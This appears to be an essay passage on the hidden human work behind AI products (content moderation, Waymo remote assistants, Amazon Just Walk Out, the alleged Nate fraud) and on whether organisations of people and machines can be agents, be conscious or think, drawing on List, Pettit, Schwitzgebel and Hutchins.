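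That answer no longer works, because developers now train language models in a similar way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that practised on maths and programming problems while software checked its final answers or ran its programs against tests. It had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, and its score on a demanding American school competition rose from about 16% to 71%. A few months later, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines language models that write programs with software that scores the results. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Human performance did not limit the system in this case, even though its language models had learned from human writing.

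Training still takes a lot of human work. R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so DeepSeek used examples that people had tidied up to train the version for release. People also have to choose the problems and write the tests. Farrell and colleagues report that recent models rely on tens of thousands of people who rate outputs. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation of workers in the Philippines who refined American models for Scale AI, whose clients include Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the newer work goes to specialists, such as the doctors and lawyers Mercor recruits to write and grade training tasks. Mercor's fast growth depends on the biggest AI companies, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI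 Companies, Documents Show*.

Mühlhoff was therefore right that machine learning needs a large workforce that is often hard to see, and this was still true well after 2019. His claim that a model's abilities can't go much beyond those of the people it learns from was wrong, or at least is now out of date. Neither point shows that the workforce is part of the finished model.

### People who work while the system runs

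People who make decisions while a system is in use have a much better claim to be part of it. Suppose the website with the content filter gets 1,000,000 posts a day. Software publishes or deletes 970,000 of them based on the model's scores, and reviewers decide the other 30,000.

The company could truthfully advertise the filter as 97% automatic, but if a reviewer takes 30 seconds over each of the other 30,000 posts, the reviews take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the software is wrong about 1% of its posts and the reviewers about 5% of theirs, which are harder. The software then makes 9,700 mistakes a day and the reviewers 1,500, for a total of 11,200. If the company removed the reviewers and published everything they would have checked, and 40% of those posts broke the rules, 12,000 bad posts would get through and the total would rise to 21,700. Deleting them all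 instead would remove 18,000 harmless posts and bring the total to 27,700. These error rates are invented, but wherever people get the difficult cases, 3% of the decisions can make a large difference to how well the system works.

Without the reviewers, the software could keep handling its 970,000 posts for some time. After a few weeks, though, engineers would have no recent verdicts for retraining, and spammers would have found new wording. The company might not notice how much worse the filter had become, since it had relied on the reviewers to find out. Removing the model would do even more damage, because reviewers would need over 1,000 shifts a day to check every post by hand.

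Mühlhoff gives almost the same example, in which people decide only where the model is uncertain. He calls the whole network a human-aided AI for content filtering. His description seems fair here, because reviewers make some of the filter's decisions. It also draws attention to the reviewers. He cites a conservative estimate that more than 100,000 people worldwide review posts for social media companies, and reports that the material has left some of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

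Workers on Mechanical Turk may be helping to run a program or to train one. If a running program relies on them to judge whether two entries in a shop's catalogue are the same product, it can't complete that step without them. If a company collects the same answers to train a model, it can dismiss the workers afterwards. The task and the pay may be identical, and the workers may not know which job they are doing. So whether people count as part of a system is a poor guide to how much they contributed or what anyone owes them.

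Driverless taxis need people less often. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told US senator Ed Markey it had never used remote driving for its cars. Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of assistants on duty worldwide at any time at about 70, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 were busy day and night, they would provide less than two minutes of help per ride on average.

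A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to a real removal test, because Waymo's driverless cars suddenly had far too little human help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. On the Saturday of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many cars asked for confirmation at around the same time that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and that it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars.

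An average of two minutes per ride is a poor guide to such a day. Assistants can cover many cars as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, published an analysis noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move one car before another could leave. That is difficult if the cars and their assistants handle each vehicle separately. For most of a journey, removing the assistants would change nothing. But when a car stops to request help, a person's answer becomes part of the driving, and the system that has to work includes both the fleet and its staff.

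Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens across the industry. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene. In its report on the replies, his office (2026) accused the companies of a "stunning lack of transparency" about their remote operators and described safety practices that varied widely between them.

### Products sold as automatic

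Companies have an incentive to present human work as the work of machines. Mechanical Turk takes its name from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside, and since AI became fashionable, journalists have looked for modern products that also rely on hidden human work. Some of the cases they have found are more complicated than the headlines suggest.

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to let shoppers take goods and leave without going to a till. In 2023, The Information reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had over 1,000 staff in India working on the system, whose tasks included labelling footage to train the model and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but accepted that its staff did both. Almost a year later the story spread widely online, often in distorted form, and many people came to believe that workers in India were watching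 shoppers and ringing up their purchases. Amazon (2024) denied this, saying that its algorithms generated receipts automatically and that staff didn't watch live video to produce them.

Both accounts may well be accurate, since software can produce a receipt that a person later checks against a recording. It matters how often people do this. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites The Information's figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, when the target was between 20 and 50. At the target rate, the reviewers would resemble Waymo's assistants. At 700, they were involved in most sales, though they may have done little more than approve the software's results. Amazon's denial concerns live video and doesn't contradict the figure. The company has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but it counted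 over 360 other locations using Just Walk Out in early 2026. Amazon's announcements don't give the current review rate, which would determine whether anyone would notice if the reviewers left.

Nate is a more extreme case, if the American authorities are right. It was a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges in a fraud complaint that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million from investors by misrepresenting how the app worked. When one investor asked in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved, Saniger gave a success rate of 93% to 97% for "the automation piece only". According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially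 zero".

The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete test purchases, and that Nate kept a "VIP" list of potential investors so staff could process their orders promptly. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a call centre with hundreds of "purchasing assistants". Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case about misleading AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

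CBS News reports from the indictment that purchases piled up after a deadly storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, and Nate set up a second call centre in Romania to deal with them. The storm served as a removal test, because a product that ran on AI with occasional human help would have slowed down only a little. At about the same time, Nate began to use "bots", simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been set up for. The SEC doesn't accept these as the AI that Saniger had promised, so replacing the workers with software wouldn't have been enough to make his claim true.

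This business can be run honestly. Mühlhoff notes that companies sometimes put click workers behind a new product until they have collected enough data to train a model. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger later said that people at Nate helped only with payment risks, labelling data, training and a few "edge cases". That description would have fit many ordinary AI products, but prosecutors object that people were making the purchases.

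Mühlhoff's view doesn't commit him to calling Nate's combination of an app and several hundred people an AI. In his examples, people's work feeds a model or fills the gaps in what it can do, and Nate allegedly had no working model. Even if the term "AI" did cover the whole arrangement, that wouldn't help Saniger, who had told investors that the app could buy things "without human intervention".

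## Can an organisation of people and machines be an artificial agent or a mind?

The company Nate bought goods for its customers whether a program or a worker in the Philippines filled in the order form. Even if those workers weren't part of an AI, the company might be an artificial thing with goals. Philosophers use the term "group agent" for an organised collective that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. If companies, courts and states are group agents, people were building artificial agents long before they built computers.

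### When a group counts as an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) argues that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence. He sets three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have belief-like states that represent how things are, desire-like states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its desires in line with its beliefs. An airline meets all three if its sales figures show that a route is losing money, its board has set a profit target, and its planners therefore drop the route. The conditions don't specify what beliefs are made of, so the figures could come from an accountant or a model.

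List then argues that describing the airline in this way is more than a figure of speech. Economists explain how firms behave by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations have treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List thinks social scientists couldn't make sense of the behaviour without such descriptions. He adds the general principle that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. So we have a provisional reason to believe that firms and states really are agents.

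This argument applies only to collectives that need such an explanation. Attributing a shared goal to the pedestrians on a street would not help explain their behaviour. Workers on strike act together, but List still treats each striker as the agent. But the members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about what it should do, as long as the group still behaves like an agent.

List's last step relies on functionalism, the view that agency depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Agency could then run on biological "hardware" in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in companies. A group agent would be an AI system whose hardware is people and the rules that connect them.

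This works only if we define AI by agency, as Russell and Norvig's textbook does. The mail-order company of 1900 would then be an AI, although the EU's definition excludes it. List also admits that people constitute a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. The mail-order company could do nothing if all its clerks left, but a trained model still works after its engineers have gone. A modern company that runs partly on models needs people both to constitute it and to design and deploy its models.

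### Verdicts that most members reject

Voting poses a problem for the simplest version of the view that "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" is just shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if, and only if, the defendant's negligence caused the harm and the defendant had a duty of care. The judges vote as follows.

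| | Negligence caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the last question, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the first two questions and then applies the law, the defendant is liable, even though two of the three judges concluded otherwise. Each judge is consistent, but there is a majority for each ground for liability and a majority against liability.

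If the three judges answered the first two questions by tossing coins, this conflict would arise about 9% of the time. Each judge can answer the two questions in four ways, which gives 64 possible combinations for the three judges. The conflict arises in the six combinations where one judge says yes to both questions, another says yes only to the first, and the third says yes only to the second.

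Pettit also describes a case in which the group's reasoning leads to a conclusion that no member accepts. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss. Each of them doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each point has a two-to-one majority, so if the group decided by voting on each point, it would have to approve the sacrifice.

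Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its own views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. The same conflict can develop over years, as when a board finds that two of its old decisions together imply a third that most directors now dislike. In Pettit's view, groups that choose consistency have minds of their own.

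The voters needn't all be human. Suppose a website deletes a post only if the post names a real person and contains a threat, and it asks a human reviewer and two different models about both conditions. The reviewer thinks the post names a real person but isn't a threat, one model gives the opposite answers, and the other says yes to both. If the site's software follows the majority on each condition, it deletes the post, even though the reviewer and one model would have kept it. It would be hard to say whether a person or a model made that decision, because the outcome depended on the rule for combining their votes.

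Irina Spiegel (2026) doesn't think any of this proves that group agents exist. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel argues that there are only individuals who coordinate their intentions, and that "the group" is a practical shorthand. In Spiegel's view, if majority voting gives a contradiction, the members have failed to form a group view, or they may need to relax their rules until they get a result that most of them accept. Spiegel compares group agents to the gas laws of thermodynamics, which are convenient but which physicists can reduce to the statistics of particles. With enough research, perhaps helped by AI, social scientists might explain what a company does person by person.

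Physicists who reduce temperature to the motion of particles don't conclude that temperature isn't real, so the comparison with gases doesn't show that group agents aren't real. But it does weaken List's claim that descriptions of group agents are indispensable, since we may use such descriptions only because the alternative is too long. Pettit's examples show that a group's verdict can differ from what most of its members think, but they don't settle this either, because anyone who knows the votes and the rule can still work out the verdict. List accepts that what the members do, under the organisation's rules, determines what the group does. Spiegel and List therefore agree about most of the facts, and disagree mainly about whether something that we usefully treat as an agent really is one. The same doubt applies to a chess program that we describe as "wanting" to protect its queen, so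 it is hardly an objection to companies in particular.

The disagreement matters in practice when an organisation causes harm. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. List would fill this gap by holding the company itself responsible. Spiegel objects that a penalty on a company always falls on particular people. For instance, American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the cost may have fallen on employees or investors who knew nothing about the misuse of data. Spiegel's objection is a good reason to be careful with fines, but it doesn't show whether the ferry company was an agent.

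### States and companies as machines

In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) begins his historical comparison of organisations and machines with Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. Hobbes thought that people tended to be more stupid in groups than alone, and he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Because Hobbes didn't think the state was clever, Runciman says it isn't exactly an AI. He calls it an artificial agent, whose power comes from acting on a scale that no individual could match.

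Runciman extends this to modern companies but not to ancient Rome, although Rome was extremely powerful and lasted longer than any state that exists today. His reason is that modern states and companies can be copied. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except prosperity, which suggests to him that a modern state follows a blueprint that can work almost regardless of the people and the place. Before the seventeenth century, he says, forms of government and business were very hard to copy elsewhere.

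Replicability may make an organisation more like a machine, but it has little to do with whether the organisation is an agent. The Roman Republic would almost certainly meet List's three conditions for agency, since its Senate heard reports, settled on aims and had armies to carry them out. Similarly, a robot that its inventor could never build again would still be a robot. Replicability is also a matter of degree. Runciman concedes that no two states or companies are ever identical, whereas an engineer can copy a trained model exactly, so a modern state may be closer to the Roman Republic in this respect than to a chatbot.

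### Is superintelligence already here?

Some writers go further and call organisations superintelligent, a word that AI researchers usually reserve for future machines far more capable than any person. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a November 2025 talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. "Superintelligence is already all around us", Weyl said, and gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that no person can do alone. One of his cases is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about building a car, so they shared the most useful information about the wider process, which helped workers improve their own step.

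Weyl's definition of intelligence, like cybernetics, emphasises feedback. It depends less on whether a system completes tasks in a human-like way than on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by some internal logic. Many companies do this, but so do many thermostats with a fault light. Weyl's other criterion, that a system can do things its members could not do alone, is also easy to meet. A French speaker and a Japanese speaker meet it when they work together, but nobody would call the pair superintelligent.

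*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* applies a similar idea to organisations that include AI agents. In this essay, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in their view the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", composite actors that are part human and part machine. One person might direct many AI agents, one AI might serve many people, or many of each might work together in changing combinations.

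Their main experimental evidence is about single models. Evans and colleagues report that models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that this partly explains why they do better on hard problems. This supports the idea that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't show how companies with AI agents perform, and the essay is mostly a forecast. All three authors belong to a Google research team. James Evans was also one of the four researchers who compared large models to print and markets in 2025 and rejected the idea that such models were intelligent agents. The 2026 essay gives models a much larger role, as members of the organisation alongside its people.

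The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sets a more demanding standard. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces the risks of AI, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, collective superintelligence combines many minds, and quality superintelligence has thoughts that ordinary minds couldn't reach. Companies come closest to the collective form, because a large enough staff can together design a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once. But they are good only at work they can divide into human-sized pieces, and Bostrom reserves even the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

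According to AISafety.info, companies fall far short on speed and quality. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and no team of people could play great chess at one second per move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. The claim about physicists is a plausible guess, and it suggests that a group's best idea depends heavily on its best member.

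These limits apply to organisations made only of people. A company that owns a good chess program can play great chess at one second per move if we count the program as part of the company. If we call the program a tool instead, the company is still slow and merely owns something fast. Anyone who says that organisations can never think faster than people is therefore assuming that the machines are not part of the organisation.

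### When AI agents fill the roles

Evans and colleagues compare a well-designed institution to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles that different people can fill. They say that an AI agent's identity will likewise matter less than whether it can perform its role. Suppose the mail-order company had survived and replaced its clerks one at a time with AI agents, while keeping the same name, rules and goals. On List's account, it would have been an artificial agent from the start, and the replacements would only have moved it from social to electronic hardware. By the end, even the EU's definition would cover nearly all of it. There would be no obvious day on which the narrower label, "AI system", began to apply.

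The company would probably behave differently, though. Suppose staff used to spend 30 days drafting and checking a contract, and managers took 10 more to approve it. If AI agents cut the first stage to an hour, the process would still take just over 10 days, about a quarter of the original 40. The slowest step limits the speed of the whole process, as Wiener pointed out about computation. The company could go much faster only by letting software approve contracts as well.

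Replacing different people with copies of one model may also make the group worse at catching mistakes. A majority of five labellers can be more accurate than any one of them, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Five copies of a model that all make the same errors are no more accurate than one. Such copies would never face the discursive dilemma, because if they all give the same answers, the majority's answers are as consistent as each copy's. In Pettit's sense, the group would have no mind beyond that of a single member. Evans et al. hope that designers will build in disagreement, which will probably require agents that differ in more than their job titles.

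Spiegel's view also becomes harder to apply when an AI agent negotiates for a company. If "the company agreed to the deal" is shorthand for what some individuals intended, there should be individuals who intended the deal. When staff negotiate, at least one person, such as the salesperson, usually does. But a manager who sets up an AI agent to negotiate may intend only that it get a good price. A defender of the shorthand could say that the company's agreement now consists of the manager's general permission plus what the program did, but this makes the shorthand much looser. The defender could instead accept that the program has intentions of its own, which would mean accepting that there are artificial agents after all.

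Another difficulty is whether an organisation of people and machines can respond to reasons. People can challenge a well-run company's conduct, and it can explain or change what it does, perhaps through an ethics committee. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". List considers the objection that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its members can, in which case a company staffed by AI agents might lose the ability. He replies that different mechanisms could produce the same ability, but he doesn't claim that truly conversable AI systems existed in 2021. In Pettit (2023), the elements of group agency include the acquiescence of members, a voice that speaks for the group and a capacity for commitment. Software can easily supply a voice, but it is less clear what it would mean for an AI agent to acquiesce in a decision rather than just be unable to refuse.

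List would let powerful organisations and autonomous AI systems operate in high-stakes settings only if they could judge right from wrong, had the information they needed to do so, and had control over their choices. If an AI system couldn't meet this standard, a legal representative would have to take full responsibility for it. A mixed organisation could presumably qualify through its human members, but only if those members still knew enough about its decisions and could still change them.

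### Could an organisation have experiences?

An organisation could be an agent without feeling anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) distinguishes awareness from experience. Awareness means having information and being able to use it, so the FBI can be aware of a suspect. Experience, also called phenomenal consciousness, is what it feels like to see red or have a headache. List thinks group agents have awareness, and asks whether they could also have experience.

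The philosopher Ned Block invented the best-known example. List describes it as a very large population, perhaps billions of people, in which each person imitates one neuron and something like the internet connects them in the pattern of a brain. If functionalism is true of experience, the population as a whole should feel something. Block presented the case as a problem for functionalism because many people find that conclusion absurd, but others have accepted it. No existing organisation is anything like this population. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so even if all eight billion people alive took part, each would have to imitate about a dozen.

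Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that an actual country may already be conscious. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way, without any immaterial soul. He thinks a materialist should accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be too. He imagines woolly creatures whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and who make friends, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare. If those creatures are conscious, then a conscious being can have separate animals as its parts. The United States might be another such being, though perhaps not a very intelligent one.

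Schwitzgebel compares the amount of information that moves around inside each. A brain's 10¹¹ neurons have about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States had about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. Most of what Americans see is the work of other people, and if even one part in 300 of that stimulation counts as communication, then

3 × 10⁸ · 10⁸ / 300 = 10¹⁴

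which is the same as the number for the brain. The match is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has measured the one part in 300, and a smaller fraction would give a much lower total. But Schwitzgebel also points out that a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons, so a conscious being may not need anything like 10¹⁴ connections.

He knows that a download isn't conscious, however many bits it contains, so he also looks at what the country does with its information. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts the country's parts, its diplomats report its positions, and its astronomers watch for asteroids that might hit it. He thinks the country monitors itself and responds to its surroundings at least as well as a rabbit does. He leaves open whether computers and roads belong to the country's body or to its environment.

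One could avoid this conclusion by saying that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this to rule out swarms of bees that feel pain as a single creature. Block replied with another thought experiment, in which tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each takes over the work of one neuron, while you go on talking and describing your feelings as before. Putnam's rule implies that you would no longer be conscious, which is also hard to believe.

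Schwitzgebel also discusses an objection from the philosopher Andy Clark, who has suggested that consciousness requires very fast, precisely timed signals of a kind found inside brains. This requirement would exclude the United States, but also any alien that thought slowly, however intelligently it conversed. Daniel Dennett told Schwitzgebel that calling a country conscious is more misleading than false, because it encourages people to imagine the country as being like a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we can avoid this by not assuming, for example, that a country's anger feels like ours.

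David Chalmers suggested a more troublesome objection, without endorsing it. The United States may be able to do complicated things mainly because its people can, and only slightly because of how they are connected. If one of the woolly creatures had two intelligent operators in its head who discussed what it should do next, it might behave just like the creature full of insects. But the operators would do nearly all the thinking, and we would have little reason to believe in a third mind. The United States seems more like the creature with two operators than like a brain, because civil servants, unlike neurons, can understand a tax law.

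Kammerer's *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* proposes a principle meant to block the conclusion. Schwitzgebel's *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* replies that this principle may not exclude every real group, makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and seems ad hoc. Schwitzgebel himself isn't firmly committed to the view that the United States is conscious. His *New Paper in Draft* (2012), which announced a draft of the argument, left open whether readers should accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a way to keep materialism without a conscious country, or distrust this kind of metaphysics.

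### Measuring integration

List tries to settle the matter with integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on each other, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this dependence. List uses a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide a system into two parts, A and B. Fix A's present state, set B's at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state is. The result, EI(B→A), shows how much A depends on B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two:

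EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

The same sum is calculated for every possible division of the system. Φ is the sum for the division that has the lowest sum relative to the size of its smaller part. A system therefore has a high Φ only if there is no easy place to cut it in two.

For example, suppose that two switches each copy the other's last position. If we set the second switch at random, the first switch's next position has 1 bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. The same is true in reverse, so Φ for the pair is 2. Now suppose there are two such pairs, with no link between them. If we cut between the pairs, neither side affects the other, so Φ for the whole is 0, even though each pair still has a Φ of 2. A company with two departments that never communicated would be like the four switches.

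List gives three reasons to expect real organisations to have a low Φ. Their departments usually depend much more on their own staff than on each other. Even in a central body such as a board, if some directors began to act at random, the rest could carry on in a fairly orderly way. And most of an organisation's information processing happens inside its members' heads, which is close to Chalmers's objection. List concludes that being a group agent feels like nothing, or close to nothing.

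Tononi's theory also contains an "exclusion postulate", which says that when one system is inside another, only the system with the highest Φ is conscious. Since a person's brain almost certainly has a higher Φ than the organisation that employs them, the organisation would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel finds this rule implausible because, in a national election with enough questions on the ballot, one more postal vote could raise the country's Φ above that of a human brain and make every voter lose consciousness without anyone noticing.

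List's conclusion depends on the theory, which is controversial. Aaronson has described a system that would have a very high Φ although it only performs a mechanical calculation. List replies that his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. But a rival account, global workspace theory, links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information and sends it back to the whole system, and List accepts that an organisation could have one. Nobody has calculated Φ for a company. List's point about the board seems right for directors who arrive with their minds made up, but less so for a group whose members respond closely to each other. A reply to List, *What it might be like to be a group agent*, argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, although their experiences would probably be very unlike ours.

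Φ depends on the physical system and not on the messages it carries, so a company would not become more integrated just because AI agents exchange messages much faster than clerks do. List says that conventional computers lack the kind of integration a mammal's cortex has. If he is right, a company that replaced its staff with software on ordinary computers would be no closer to having experiences of its own, and it would also lose the experiences of the people who left. Schwitzgebel's argument relies on what a system does, so it gives no clear reason to think that the replacement would matter to whether the company has experiences of its own.

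### Interests beyond the members'

Companies already have legal rights, but on List's account this doesn't mean that the law treats them as having interests. He calls some rights "derivative", meaning that they depend on the good they do for others. A university, for example, can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it to teach people. Other rights, such as a person's right not to be tortured, don't depend on the holder being useful to anyone. List would give companies and AI systems derivative rights at most. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies have some of the same free-speech rights as individuals, which List thinks is justified only if it serves the interests of individual people.

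List has to justify this difference because he has argued that people and companies can both be agents. If agency were enough for moral status, a sufficiently capable company would deserve the same concern as a person. He rejects being human as the dividing line because it would be arbitrary and exclude apes. He proposes that nothing matters for its own sake unless it has experiences or at least the potential for them. People and many animals meet this condition, but as far as he can tell, companies and the AI systems of 2021 don't.

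A group can have goals that its members lack. The three employees' company could be committed to a pay sacrifice that all of them oppose, and a charity might keep raising money to survive when everyone involved would be better off closing it. But something can have a goal even if it can't be harmed. A thermostat has a target temperature, and nobody wrongs it by switching it off. If List is right about experience, the charity's survival matters only for its effects on its staff, its donors and the people it helps. If Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, breaking it up might harm the country as well as its citizens, although we would have little idea what that harm was like.

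List allows that machines with a more brain-like design might one day be conscious. A company that used such machines would then have to consider their interests along with those of its human staff, even if the company itself still felt nothing. But each time the mail-order company replaced a clerk with an AI agent running on today's kind of hardware, it would have one fewer member whom its closure could hurt, though it might still pursue its own survival just as effectively.

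## Does the thinking belong to the whole system or to its parts?

When a group works something out, the thinking may happen only in its members' heads, with instruments and files as aids, or it may belong to the people and their instruments together. Hutchins argued that the second is true of some kinds of work. He based this on two jobs he had watched closely, guiding a warship into harbour and landing an airliner.

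### How a ship finds its position

Hutchins came to study navigation partly by accident. In 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines, and he went up to the bridge for fresh air during his last few hours. The navigation team there caught his attention, as he recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

One person can usually navigate a large ship alone, but near a harbour there is too much to do, and on the ship Hutchins studied, a team of up to ten people took over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine the team usually repeated every three minutes. At a signal over the intercom, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sighted three landmarks through an instrument called an alidade and reported each landmark's bearing, its direction as an angle from north. A recorder on the bridge logged each bearing and repeated it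 aloud. The plotter then used a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart through the landmark at that angle. The ship had to be somewhere on that line, so two lines were enough to give its position.

The third line exposes mistakes. Suppose a landmark is 2 nautical miles away and an observer misreads its bearing by 3 degrees. The line on the chart will miss the ship by 2 × sin 3°, or about 0.1 nautical miles (nearly 200 metres). With only two lines, the plotter would mark the wrong spot without warning, because two lines still cross at a single point when one is wrong. Three lines almost never meet at exactly one point, so they form a small triangle, and an error in any of them makes the triangle bigger.

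Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them. An observer may treat a bearing as three digits on a scale and not notice that it points in an absurd direction. The plotter, who has to turn the digits back into a direction, is more likely to notice. Sailors also start with the simple job of taking bearings and then move on to plotting, so the person who finds an error has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned this. If the navy replaced the observers with cameras, it might get better bearings, but after some years it would have plotters with no experience of taking bearings.

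No single member of a ship's navigation team computes the ship's position. Observers sight the landmarks, and the plotter, who combines their bearings on the chart, then knows where the ship is. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, calls such results joint accomplishments that can't be attributed to any individual.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a ship's navigation team reorganised its work when its usual routine failed. Each member did what seemed necessary at their own station, and a workable division of the calculation emerged before any of them had thought of it. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before its members did. "Discovered" is a strong word, since people also wear a shortcut across a lawn without planning it, and we don't say that the lawn discovered the route. But an account of what each sailor was thinking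 would leave out how the team arrived at its new procedure.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner needs a different wing shape for slow flight. As it slows to land, the pilots extend slats and flaps, movable panels on the front and back edges of the wings. If they do this too late, the wings may stop producing enough lift, and if they do it too early, the air puts too much load on the panels. The right speeds for extending them depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots need a new set for each landing.

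Hutchins traces these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. A display shows the aircraft's weight, say 121,600 pounds. The pilot who isn't flying opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to the matching speeds around the rim of an airspeed dial. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time.

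Later, when the needle on the dial falls towards the marker at 227, the pilot who is flying calls for the first setting, and the other pilot moves a lever to the label with that name. The pilots only have to see that the needle is close to a marker and know what the marker means, so nobody has to recall or even read the number 227. The manufacturer's engineers worked out the speeds for each weight long before, so the crew only has to find the right card.

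On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying has to call out if the speed is more than 5 knots from the target. An orange pointer on the dial marks the target, and its base is about 10 knots wide, so the pilot can check whether the needle is over any part of it. The engineers made the base that wide so that it would be easy to find and never hide more than one large mark on the scale, and hadn't thought of using it to check the speed this way.

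Hutchins thinks the markers give the pilots a different and easier task, while a larger system does the remembering. He thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, as many people would, because the pilots' own memories are no better than before. In his words, the cockpit's memory "is not made primarily of pilot memory". He calls the process memory because the system creates a representation inside itself, keeps it, and uses it later to organise what happens.

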